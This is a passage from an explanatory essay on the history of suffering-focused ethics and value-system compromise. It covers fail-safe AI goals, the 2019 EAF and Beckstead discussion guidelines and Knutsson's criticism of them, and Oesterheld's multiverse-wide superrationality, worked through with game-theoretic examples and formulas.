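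Gloor called such measures positive, or at worst "unobjectionable", by the standards of virtually all other value systems. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a cause or cure for risks of astronomical suffering*, likewise described preventing suffering on an astronomical scale as a common interest of many value systems. Few popular moral views, if any, count such suffering as good. But people who agree that it should be prevented may still disagree about how much to give up to prevent it.

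The backup goal is an example. Suppose the main goal will lead either to a wonderful future, worth 100 to everyone, or to a terrible one, while the backup is worth 10. A classical utilitarian who scores the terrible future at −100 wants the backup to take over if the chance of a wonderful future is below 55%. A suffering reducer who scores it at −1,000 wants the backup to take over if that chance is below about 92%. If the chance is between those figures, the suffering reducer wants the backup to take over to prevent a catastrophe, but the classical utilitarian thinks that would throw away a good future. Gloor recognised that it would be difficult to find safety criteria that people with different values could all accept.

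He also made a rough guess that an AI that values simulations of happy minds could cooperate with suffering reducers by giving up no more than 15% of those simulations, which might avoid most of the suffering it would otherwise cause. In Tomasik's framework, suppose that suffering reducers have a probability *p* of winning control and would then create no such simulations. Risk-neutral happiness maximisers can expect a fraction 1 − *p* of the maximum from a fight and 85% from the deal, so they should accept if *p* is above 15%. A minority with a 5% chance of winning could secure only the safeguards that require the smallest sacrifices, unless the maximisers were willing to give up more than the bargain required.

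Gloor suggested in the subtitle of his paper that fail-safe measures "might be our top intervention". A year later, Oesterheld agreed that they were cooperative and worth investigating, but reported that concrete work on them had so far been difficult. He thought they were unlikely to be a top priority for the kind of cooperation he was proposing. Gloor may still be right that avoiding a range of terrible futures is easier than hitting one ideal future, but researchers also have to know which present-day design choices lead to the terrible ones.

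### The cost to a minority view

By 2019, cooperation had begun to affect what suffering reducers said in public. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) advised FRI, its parent foundation and others who shared their concerns. They worried that readers might try to cause human extinction if they believed that the future would probably contain more bad than good, that they should act on their own calculations even when nearly everyone else disagreed, and that they should take unconventional ideas literally.

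They therefore recommended writing about practical ways to prevent astronomical suffering "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". If writers did discuss this, the guidelines asked them to go beyond academic norms in presenting the best arguments against their own position. The guidelines cited Tomasik, Ord and Oesterheld on the benefits of cooperation, but took no position on whether moral advocacy in general was uncooperative. They also told writers not to lie or distort their views, and to choose honesty if it conflicted with cooperation.

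In response, Nick Beckstead of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, wrote a counterpart for people who worked mainly on preventing extinction, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019). The two sets of guidelines amounted to a real trade between value systems. Beckstead asked his readers to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still have a future with great suffering in it, and to state assumptions that suffering reducers might reject, such as that future lives will be good on average. They could also discuss AI safety work designed to limit harm, if they felt comfortable doing so. Ord, Shulman and several leading effective altruist organisations endorsed the document, in which Beckstead also recommended Tomasik's essay on being nice.

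Simon Knutsson, a philosopher and former FRI researcher, thought the trade suppressed a minority view. Knutsson (2019) pointed out that Open Philanthropy awarded the foundation $1 million in July 2019, the month he first saw the guidelines, and that Beckstead was one of the two people who investigated the grant. He gathered from a conversation with a manager at the foundation that it might not have received the grant if it had not written the guidelines. He also said he was told, in essence, that he could probably get funding in future if he followed them.

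Knutsson doubted that fear of violence was the whole explanation. Critics of classical utilitarianism have long objected that it would justify killing everyone if equally happy or happier beings replaced them, yet the people behind the guidelines had promoted similar views. He did not claim to have conclusive evidence for everything he alleged, or accuse anyone at the foundation or FRI of malicious intentions. He asked FRI to remove him from its website that July.

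He later put his questions to both organisations. According to Knutsson (2019), Stefan Torges, the foundation's co-executive director, first replied that he could not share further information, and then that the foundation was not interested in discussing the matter. Open Philanthropy told Knutsson it had nothing to add to its page about the grant. Whether the grant depended on the guidelines therefore remains unknown.

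In its plans for 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation said it wanted people who took up its concerns to share its commitment against violence too, and it hoped to end the isolation of suffering-focused researchers. It also expected the guidelines to increase interest from major funders and mentioned the Open Philanthropy grant as relevant, but did not call the guidelines a condition. After feedback from others in the movement, it had also decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research, which it considered more pressing anyway.

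The two-year grant, if spent evenly, would cover about half of the foundation's $994,000 budget for 2020. That gave the foundation a strong reason to stay on good terms with the funder, although it also had enough reserves for 15 months. Besides money, the foundation got to give input in return on more widely read works, including Ord's forthcoming book. In a message that Knutsson quotes, Torges acknowledged that the foundation would promote pessimism about the future less, but he thought public discussion would still improve because of this input.

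A reader of the foundation's plans argued that the trade was asymmetric because people who value happiness already oppose astronomical suffering and give up little by mentioning it, whereas suffering-focused writers had to weaken their own case. The foundation replied that both documents recommended moral uncertainty and attention to the other side's arguments, that balanced writing would persuade more people, and that most of the feedback had been favourable. It promised to review the arrangement at the end of 2020 and drop it if necessary. The reader still saw a difference but accepted that the trade might be fair.

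Beckstead mostly asked his side to add something, while the foundation asked its side to leave out a claim that some of them considered central. Tomasik's theory predicts such uneven terms when one side has far more money and supporters. The trade may still have been good for people who mainly wanted to prevent suffering, since larger organisations began to discuss their practical concerns. It was worse for those who, like Knutsson, wanted philosophers to debate pessimistic views openly.

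It also affected readers who had no part in the deal. Tomasik had argued in 2013 that factions which welcome open debate gain from it, but readers who don't know that writers have agreed to play down certain arguments can't allow for that. The foundation published its guidelines in December 2019 and conceded that it should have done so sooner.

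## 2017: from bargaining on Earth to cooperation across the multiverse

Most of the reasons for cooperating in Tomasik's essays depend on people finding out how others have behaved. A text-editor club can retaliate at next year's fair, but no one can retaliate against a faction that has won the race to build AGI. In a paper FRI published on 10 August 2017, Oesterheld proposed a reason to cooperate that does not require anyone to observe, repay or punish anything. If distant agents think about such decisions much as we do, our cooperation is evidence that they cooperate too, even if no signal can pass between us. Oesterheld named the idea multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), and researchers later renamed it evidential cooperation in large worlds.

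### Twenty players who think alike

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced the term "superrationality" in *Scientific American* in 1983. Oesterheld explains it with a game adapted from Hofstadter's article. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without talking to each other. Each C gives $2 to every other player, and each D gives $5 to the player who sends it. They learn from the letter that the organiser chose them because they think alike about strange problems like this one. Each player cares only about her own money, and they will play only once.

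Each player gets 19 × $2 = $38 if everyone answers C, but only $5 if everyone answers D. Yet whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by answering D, so under standard game theory, each should answer D.

If the other 19 players are exact copies of the first, all 20 will reach the same answer. The only possible results for her are then $38 and $5, so she should answer C. Her choice does not cause theirs. Hofstadter compared the players' reasoning to long division. Schoolchildren do not choose what 507 divided by 13 is, and everyone who works it out correctly gets the same result.

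Real players are not copies, so whether a player should cooperate depends on how strongly her answer correlates with the others' answers. Let Δ be the amount by which each other player's chance of answering C is higher if she answers C than if she answers D. If she cooperates, she can expect an extra 19 × 2 × Δ = 38Δ dollars from the others, but she gives up $5. She should cooperate if Δ is above 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

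With only two players, the similarity has to be much greater. Suppose that the Emacs club expects the Vi club to make the same choice as itself with probability *p*. Helping with the fair is then worth 10*p* − 2.5(1 − *p*), and working on its own booth is worth 7.5*p* + 20(1 − *p*). Helping is better only if *p* is above 90%, a Δ of 80 percentage points. When the clubs relied on retaliation, they had to give next year's fair a weight of at least 0.8. The two figures match because in both cases a club gives up 10 for the prospect of help worth 12.5. Similarity can therefore replace a long relationship as a reason to help.

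Hofstadter tried a similar game on 20 friends and colleagues and was dismayed when 14 of them defected. One defector, Scott Buresh, assumed that everyone thought the way he did. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, predicted that a third of the players would, and then defected because that earns the most against a fixed number of cooperators. He used his similarity to the others to predict their choices but ignored it when making his own.

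Information about the other players can remove the reason to cooperate. In one of Oesterheld's variations, a postal worker with an excellent record tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice then gives her almost no further evidence about the others, so she does better to defect, and if everyone hears such a prediction, most of them will. Psychologists observed something similar in an experiment with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When players knew that the other player had defected, 97% defected, and when they knew that the other had cooperated, 84% did, but only 63% defected when they knew nothing. Some players may have treated their own choice as evidence about the other person's, although the standard explanation is that they were irrational.

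### From a game to a multiverse

People on Earth seldom meet someone who thinks so much like them but about whom they otherwise know so little. Oesterheld argues that the universe probably contains a great many such people. He uses "multiverse" for any universe, or set of universes, large enough to hold many civilisations that can never interact. A single infinite space would be enough, and in 2003 the cosmologist Max Tegmark called that the simplest and most popular model.

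These distant reasoners may have quite different goals. A theory of rational choice concerns how to reach goals, whatever they are, so twenty sadists playing for hours of torture would have the same reason to answer C as twenty people playing for dollars. Oesterheld also notes that Tomasik and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky agree that a good theory of choice has to consider more than what a choice causes, although their values differ significantly.

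Some of these agents will care about what happens here, just as a suffering reducer on Earth may care about suffering wherever it occurs. Oesterheld imagines a suffering reducer in a world with very little suffering left. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or help create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value such things. In another part of the multiverse, an art lover lives in a world that has plenty of art but still has wars and loneliness, which she could relieve with little loss to art. If the two think alike, the suffering reducer's generosity is evidence that the art lover will be generous too.

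The argument does not apply to everyone. Oesterheld's imaginary Namuhs care only about other Namuhs, who could not exist under our laws of physics, so nobody here can do anything for them. Potential partners must care about results, not only their own conduct, and others must be able to work out roughly what they want. Partners must also have something to gain. A queen who wants only paperclips and a king in another universe who wants only staples gain nothing by using their steel for each other, as in Tomasik's footnote about the same two goals.

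### Help that nobody repays

Reciprocity normally requires that the people we help can help us. Oesterheld drops this requirement, and illustrates this with a long line of players who do not know their positions. Each can give $5 to the next player in line or keep $2. Players cannot reward the person behind them for giving, so repeating the game would make no difference. But a player who gives has reason to think that the similar player behind her gives too, which would leave her with $5 instead of $2.

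If the players know their positions, cooperation can unravel. The first player has nobody behind her and keeps the $2. The second foresees this and does the same, and so does each player after her. Similarly, two clubs that know the fair will run for exactly five years have no selfish reason to help in any of those years. Oesterheld proposes following the policy one would have committed to before learning one's position, which decision theorists call being updateless.

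He applies the same reasoning to an advanced civilisation that meets a primitive one. The advanced civilisation's advisers recommend destroying the weaker one and taking its resources. But its leaders do not know whether a still stronger civilisation will one day find them. If they show mercy, they have more reason to expect mercy from others who think as they do.

This suggests an answer to the question Tomasik left open in 2013 of why the winner of an AGI race would keep a promise. Suppose the ecologists win on Earth, and welfarists who reason similarly win on another planet. By honouring the deal, the ecologists gain evidence that the distant welfarists will preserve some wildlife, so they have a reason to keep it even if no one on Earth can punish them. However, this works only if the winner cares about other planets and accepts this reasoning, and the losers would have to know that before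 they gave up the race.

Oesterheld's account also changes the argument against secret cheating, which Tomasik had opposed mainly because it might be exposed. In Oesterheld's account, exposure is irrelevant. An agent that only pretends to help has reason to expect that similar agents are pretending too, so it gains nothing from the deception.

Oesterheld does exclude agents who never reason in this way. Their decisions do not correlate with those of agents who do, so they give no one a reason to help them. He puts young children, animals and most philosophers in this group. He says that he still cares about them for their own sake, but, as in Tomasik's bargains, animals count in the compromise only because some participants care about them.

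### How much to give

Oesterheld keeps Tomasik's rule of helping when it takes little sacrifice as the most modest of several rules of thumb, but his mathematics supports a more demanding one. Suppose *n* agents always make the same choice. Each can produce a benefit *b*_own for its own values, or a benefit *b*_other for each of *k* agents chosen at random. If all of them help others, each agent can expect help from *n* × *k*/*n* = *k* of them. Helping is therefore better if

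*k* × *b*_other > *b*_own.

When each agent can help one other agent, it should do so whenever the benefit even slightly exceeds the sacrifice. Two perfectly correlated text-editor clubs would therefore both help with the fair, though Tomasik's rule might not require it. Perfect correlation replaces the airtight bargains he had imagined.

The rule assumes that the agents face exactly the same decision, that their choices are perfectly correlated, that they can all benefit to the same extent, and that helping one neither helps nor harms the others. Oesterheld calls these assumptions unrealistic. For less symmetrical cases, he proposes that every participant should act on the same weighted sum of everyone's values:

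*u*\* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ.

Here *u*₁ scores outcomes by the first participant's values, λ₁ is the weight those values receive, and so on. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi shows that the compromise must be a sum of this form if it obeys the usual axioms of expected utility and ranks one gamble above another only if at least one participant does. The theorem does not determine the size of the weights, so an agent could even give all the weight to herself.

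Oesterheld argues against favouring one's own values in this way because agents then miss out on gains from cooperating. If two agents can each produce 10 units of value for themselves or 11 for the other, but both give their own values one and a half times the weight, each will produce for itself and both will end up with 10 instead of 11.

Choosing impartial weights is harder. One method is to score each agent's worst outcome as 0 and best as 1, and add up the scores. But a millionaire would then devote half her resources to a beggar's aims and get very little in return, so she would have no reason to take part. Oesterheld prefers weights that give every participant the same expected gain, perhaps in proportion to the resources each contributes. He suggests scaling each set of values so that all sets' scores vary by the same amount across the possible outcomes, as a promising way to find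 these weights. A rich participant's values would still count for more than a poor one's, so the objection that this amounts to "might makes right" applies here too.

Tomasik's curve for the ecologists and welfarists shows how weights can select a deal. With even odds, equal gains give each side 61.8 points. The parties reach that deal if they maximise the sum of their points, weighting the welfarists' by about 1.24 and the ecologists' by 1. Weighting the welfarists' points by about 1.22 instead gives Nash's solution. Choosing the weights therefore poses the same problem as choosing how to divide the surplus.

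Sometimes no set of weights guarantees that everyone gains. Oesterheld describes three players who can send each other cake. The first likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, the second likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and the third likes both equally. If the first two players value a cake of their less-liked flavour at 1 point, and the third values any cake at 1, the cakes they start with are worth 3, 3 and 1. Sharing them out differently could raise this to 5, 4 and 2. But maximising any weighted sum gives each flavour entirely to the player with the highest weighted score per cake, so at least one player gets nothing, unless players tie, in which case the sum does not determine who gets the cake. The weighted sum of paperclips and staples has the same problem.

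Oesterheld suspects that suitable weights exist when small changes in the weights only slightly change what each participant can expect. That seems more likely across a vast number of different decisions than in one division of six cakes. Some participants may still have to accept a loss in the part of the multiverse they can see.

He illustrates this with two agents who will each control a cake machine. One gets two points from a strawberry cake and one from a vanilla cake, and the other has the reverse taste. Each can send one cake to herself or 1.2 cakes to the other, but they do not yet know which flavour the machines will make. If both feed themselves, each expects 1.5 points. If they agree in advance to maximise the sum of their points, all the cake goes to whoever likes the flavour better. She gets 4.4 points and the other gets none, so each expects 2.2. If they wait to learn the flavour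 and then choose weights that let both gain, they get 2.4 and 1.2, an average of 1.8. Agreeing in advance gives the highest expected score, but the agent who likes the flavour less must then keep the agreement even though she would do better by eating her own cake.

### A reason to promote ordinary cooperation

Oesterheld argues that a person who accepts MSR should still encourage others to cooperate for ordinary reasons, even if they have never heard of MSR or find it absurd. Suppose two players on Earth are in a prisoner's dilemma, their value systems are equally common elsewhere, and the person who accepts MSR has no stake in the result. Since the compromise gives weight to both value systems, she should act as though she wanted the players' total payoff to be as large as possible.

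| Player 1's choice | Player 2's choice | Payoffs (player 1, player 2) | Value to the third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2, 2 | 4 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0, 3 | 3 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3, 0 | 3 |
| Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | 2 |

The total rises by 1 each time she persuades a player to cooperate. For ways to do this, Oesterheld refers readers to Tomasik's catalogue, *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise*, and to a chapter of Axelrod's book. He thus gives a new argument for treaties, transparency and dialogue, which Tomasik had recommended to suffering reducers as a way to advance their own goals.

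There are exceptions. If mutual defection gave each player 1.6, the total would be 3.2, and persuading only one of them to cooperate would reduce it to 3. A deal between the two players could also harm a third value system that is common elsewhere.

If player 1 accepts MSR, he judges outcomes by their total payoff, so in a single game he does better by cooperating whatever player 2 does. But in a repeated game, player 2 could exploit him forever. Retaliating against a defection lowers that round's total from 3 to 2, but if player 2 then cooperates, each later round totals 4 instead of 3. Oesterheld therefore expects player 1 to punish defection to some extent, and leaves the best strategy for further research.

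### Why suffering reducers should stop pulling

MSR is less favourable to the advocacy of suffering-focused ethics. Oesterheld compares values to ropes that groups pull in different directions. Someone who cares unusually strongly about suffering, in a civilisation with average concern for it, would normally try to increase that concern even if people then cared less about nature or happiness. But if she does, she has reason to expect that those elsewhere who reason as she does, but care less than average about suffering, are pulling the other way.

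For example, suppose two civilisations each give suffering 50 out of 100 points of concern. Campaigners in one raise this to 60, while people in the other who think like them but care more about happiness lower it to 40. The average is still 50, and both groups have used effort that could have gone towards something they both want.

This conflicts with Tomasik's July 2015 advice that negative utilitarians should promote suffering-focused views. Oesterheld allows an exception when a civilisation's values are far from the average among superrational agents, because moving them towards that average may help. But nobody knows where the average is, and a suffering reducer will be tempted to decide that her civilisation cares too little about suffering.

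His argument allows for some of the institute's work. He expects many agents to want others to reflect on their values, so a fair argument about suffering may be useful if its author would also welcome a different conclusion. He also favours extending moral concern beyond one's own nation and species, since aliens have no reason to share those loyalties. He suspects many of them would think less of our civilisation if it continued to mistreat animals. He generally recommends pluralism, which goes against his own inclinations too, since he describes himself as primarily a utilitarian.

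Perhaps Oesterheld's most important recommendation is that researchers make sure a superintelligent AI would reason correctly about decisions, so that it could discover superrational cooperation for itself. People know very little about the values of distant civilisations, but such an AI might be able to work them out. If it found that there were no other agents, it could stop spending resources on them. Humans would still have to give it good values, because its original aims would affect the compromise.

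### How much the essays contributed

The acknowledgements provide the best evidence of how the idea arose. Oesterheld writes that it came to him after a conversation with Gloor about decision theory and the multiverse. Before writing the paper, he discussed it extensively with Gloor, Shulman and Tomasik, and he also thanks Vollmer and Caviola. The people behind the compromise essays helped to develop the idea, but the conversation that prompted it was not about compromise.

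The paper also has much in common with the essays. Besides Tomasik's catalogue, Oesterheld cites Gloor's work on AI safety, and he quotes Ord's remark that opposed charities should cancel out their donations. He writes about gains from compromise between value systems, and his first example is a suffering reducer deciding whether to help people who value other things. His most modest rule of thumb is almost the same as Tomasik's. He does not credit Tomasik, who thought most people would regard the rule as common sense.

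The Center on Long-Term Risk's web edition of Tomasik's 2014 essay includes a section on superrationality by Oesterheld. The section cites his 2017 paper, so it was added after the original essay. It shows that Oesterheld and the institute saw the two arguments as related once the paper existed, not that Tomasik anticipated the paper. Oesterheld built his proposal on the debate over whether defection is rational in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Tomasik mentions this debate elsewhere on the page but sets it aside because most of life has more than one round.

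The mechanism has a separate history. Philosophers discussed the basic argument in 1977 and 1981, before Hofstadter named superrationality. Oesterheld says that the fullest earlier treatment is in Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*, and that the book strongly influenced his own chapter on the subject. Drescher had already argued that this kind of cooperation does not require the beneficiary to reciprocate. He also discussed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which the universe constantly splits into branches, but did not connect it with superrationality.

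Others had come close to making that connection. In 2010 Paul Almond discussed how a civilisation's decisions might be evidence about what other civilisations decide. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that if we built an AI prepared to cooperate with distant civilisations, it might be more likely that they would do the same. Someone who had never read Tomasik could therefore have made the connection.

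The essays probably contributed more to the proposal's purpose than to its logic. Tomasik and his colleagues had spent four years asking what a small group with unusual values could gain by helping others, and someone asking that question would quickly see why superrationality mattered. The evidence does not show that Oesterheld needed the essays to reach his idea, but he developed it among people who already had a use for it.

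### Weak correlations

Oesterheld answers the objection that nobody in a distant galaxy thinks enough like us by pointing to the number of agents in the multiverse. He accepts that most correlations will be weak, and that 99.99% of agents may not correlate with us at all. But if a billion agents remain, and our cooperation makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more cooperators.

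This answer depends on whose values the ten million help. If each of the billion agents has unique values and helps one other at random, we can expect to receive one hundredth of a favour from the extra help. Helping would then be worthwhile only if it did more than a hundred times as much good for others as we could do for ourselves. Oesterheld's formula for two players gives the same threshold, with helping worthwhile only if *b*_other exceeds *b*_own/Δ.

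Numbers do help if many distant agents share our values, because similar reasoners elsewhere can then benefit us by helping any of them. Suppose *N* agents hold each value system, and each can help one other value system. If we cooperate, our values can expect *N*Δ additional favours from others. They lose what we would have done for them ourselves, and some of what our *N* − 1 allies would have done. Cooperation is worthwhile if

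*N*Δ × *b*_other > (1 + (*N* − 1)Δ) × *b*_own.

With Δ at 1%, the benefit to others must be 100 times the sacrifice when *N* is 1, about twice the sacrifice when *N* is 100, and 1.0001 times the sacrifice when *N* is a million, regardless of the number of value systems.

A more serious problem is that our decisions may correlate more strongly with those of agents who share our values, because the genes, experiences and books that shape how people reason also shape what they want. If our choice raises our allies' chance of cooperating by 10 percentage points and everyone else's by 1, then we should help others only when it does at least ten times as much good, however many agents the universe contains. Oesterheld replies that people with all kinds of values can use the same decision theory, but he leaves open how far agents with the same values form clusters, and the strength of his proposal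 depends heavily on this.

He is less worried that some agents might do the opposite of what we do. If we learned that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated, we would hardly conclude that the others were less likely to cooperate. Agents also can't all do the opposite of one another, since two agents who both do the opposite of a third act alike.

### Unknown values and unequal positions

Oesterheld argues that although we have never met the people whose values we are supposed to serve, our ignorance gives us no reason to favour our own values, because we also do not know how common ours are elsewhere. People on Earth already disagree widely, so other human value systems are probably about as common in the multiverse as ours. Some measures, such as research and improving how AI systems make decisions, do not require us to know anyone's values yet.

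In a later commentary, the Center on Long-Term Risk proposed starting with the values that people on Earth hold, especially those of people who take MSR seriously. It argued that considering three value systems takes less effort than considering three hundred, and that we can do the most for the value systems we know best. This makes the proposal more practical, though its sample of values comes from only one planet.

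The commentary is more pessimistic about differences in the participants' positions. Some value systems are popular or easy to help, while others are obscure. A member of a small group may take special care not to neglect small groups, and assume that similar reasoners everywhere will do the same. But if she does so only because her own group is small, her choice is no evidence of what members of large groups will do. The commentary calls this mistake "superrationalizing". Suffering reducers could easily make it. They could also make the opposite mistake of always working on what the majority wants while trusting that someone else will look after their own concerns.

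Later theorists, including Johannes Treutlein, who had commented on Oesterheld's paper, have tried to model how agents could settle on a common compromise. This is difficult because agents in different situations have different options, so they may not agree on which action counts as cooperating. Oesterheld's answer, a shared commitment to one weighted sum, helps only if similar agents would also choose similar weights.

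### Causal decision theory

According to causal decision theory, a rational agent considers only what her action would cause. A causal decision theorist defects in Hofstadter's game even against exact copies of herself, because her answer has no effect on theirs. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% chose the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and about 20% chose the other. No experiment can settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

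Oesterheld finds the arguments against causal decision theory much more convincing, but he offers its supporters reason to take MSR seriously. A causal decision theorist who knew that someone would copy her tomorrow would want to commit today to cooperating with the copies, because her commitment would cause theirs. If the many-worlds interpretation is right, near-copies of her come into existence all the time, so she should make such a commitment now. This argument does not extend to distant aliens, whose decisions she can't influence even by committing in advance.

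His other reason is that few people should be completely certain of the causal theory. In the example with a million agents for each value system and Δ at 1%, suppose helping gives up 1 unit of value and provides 2 to others. If evidence counts, the decision to help is worth 20,000 − 10,001 = 9,999 to our values. If only causes count, it loses 1. Someone who maximised expected value across the two theories would help even if she gave the evidential view a probability only slightly above 1 in 10,000.

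The Center on Long-Term Risk's commentary rejects a strong wager of this sort because a compromise with more participants must also serve more value systems, so each receives a smaller share. This objection holds when the added participants bring new value systems, which cancel out of the calculation. It does not refute the version above, in which the stakes rise because more agents share our values. But that version still assumes that we correlate equally with everyone. If our choice raised our allies' chance of cooperating by 2 percentage points and everyone else's by 1, helping would gain 20,000 and lose about 20,001, and the wager would disappear.
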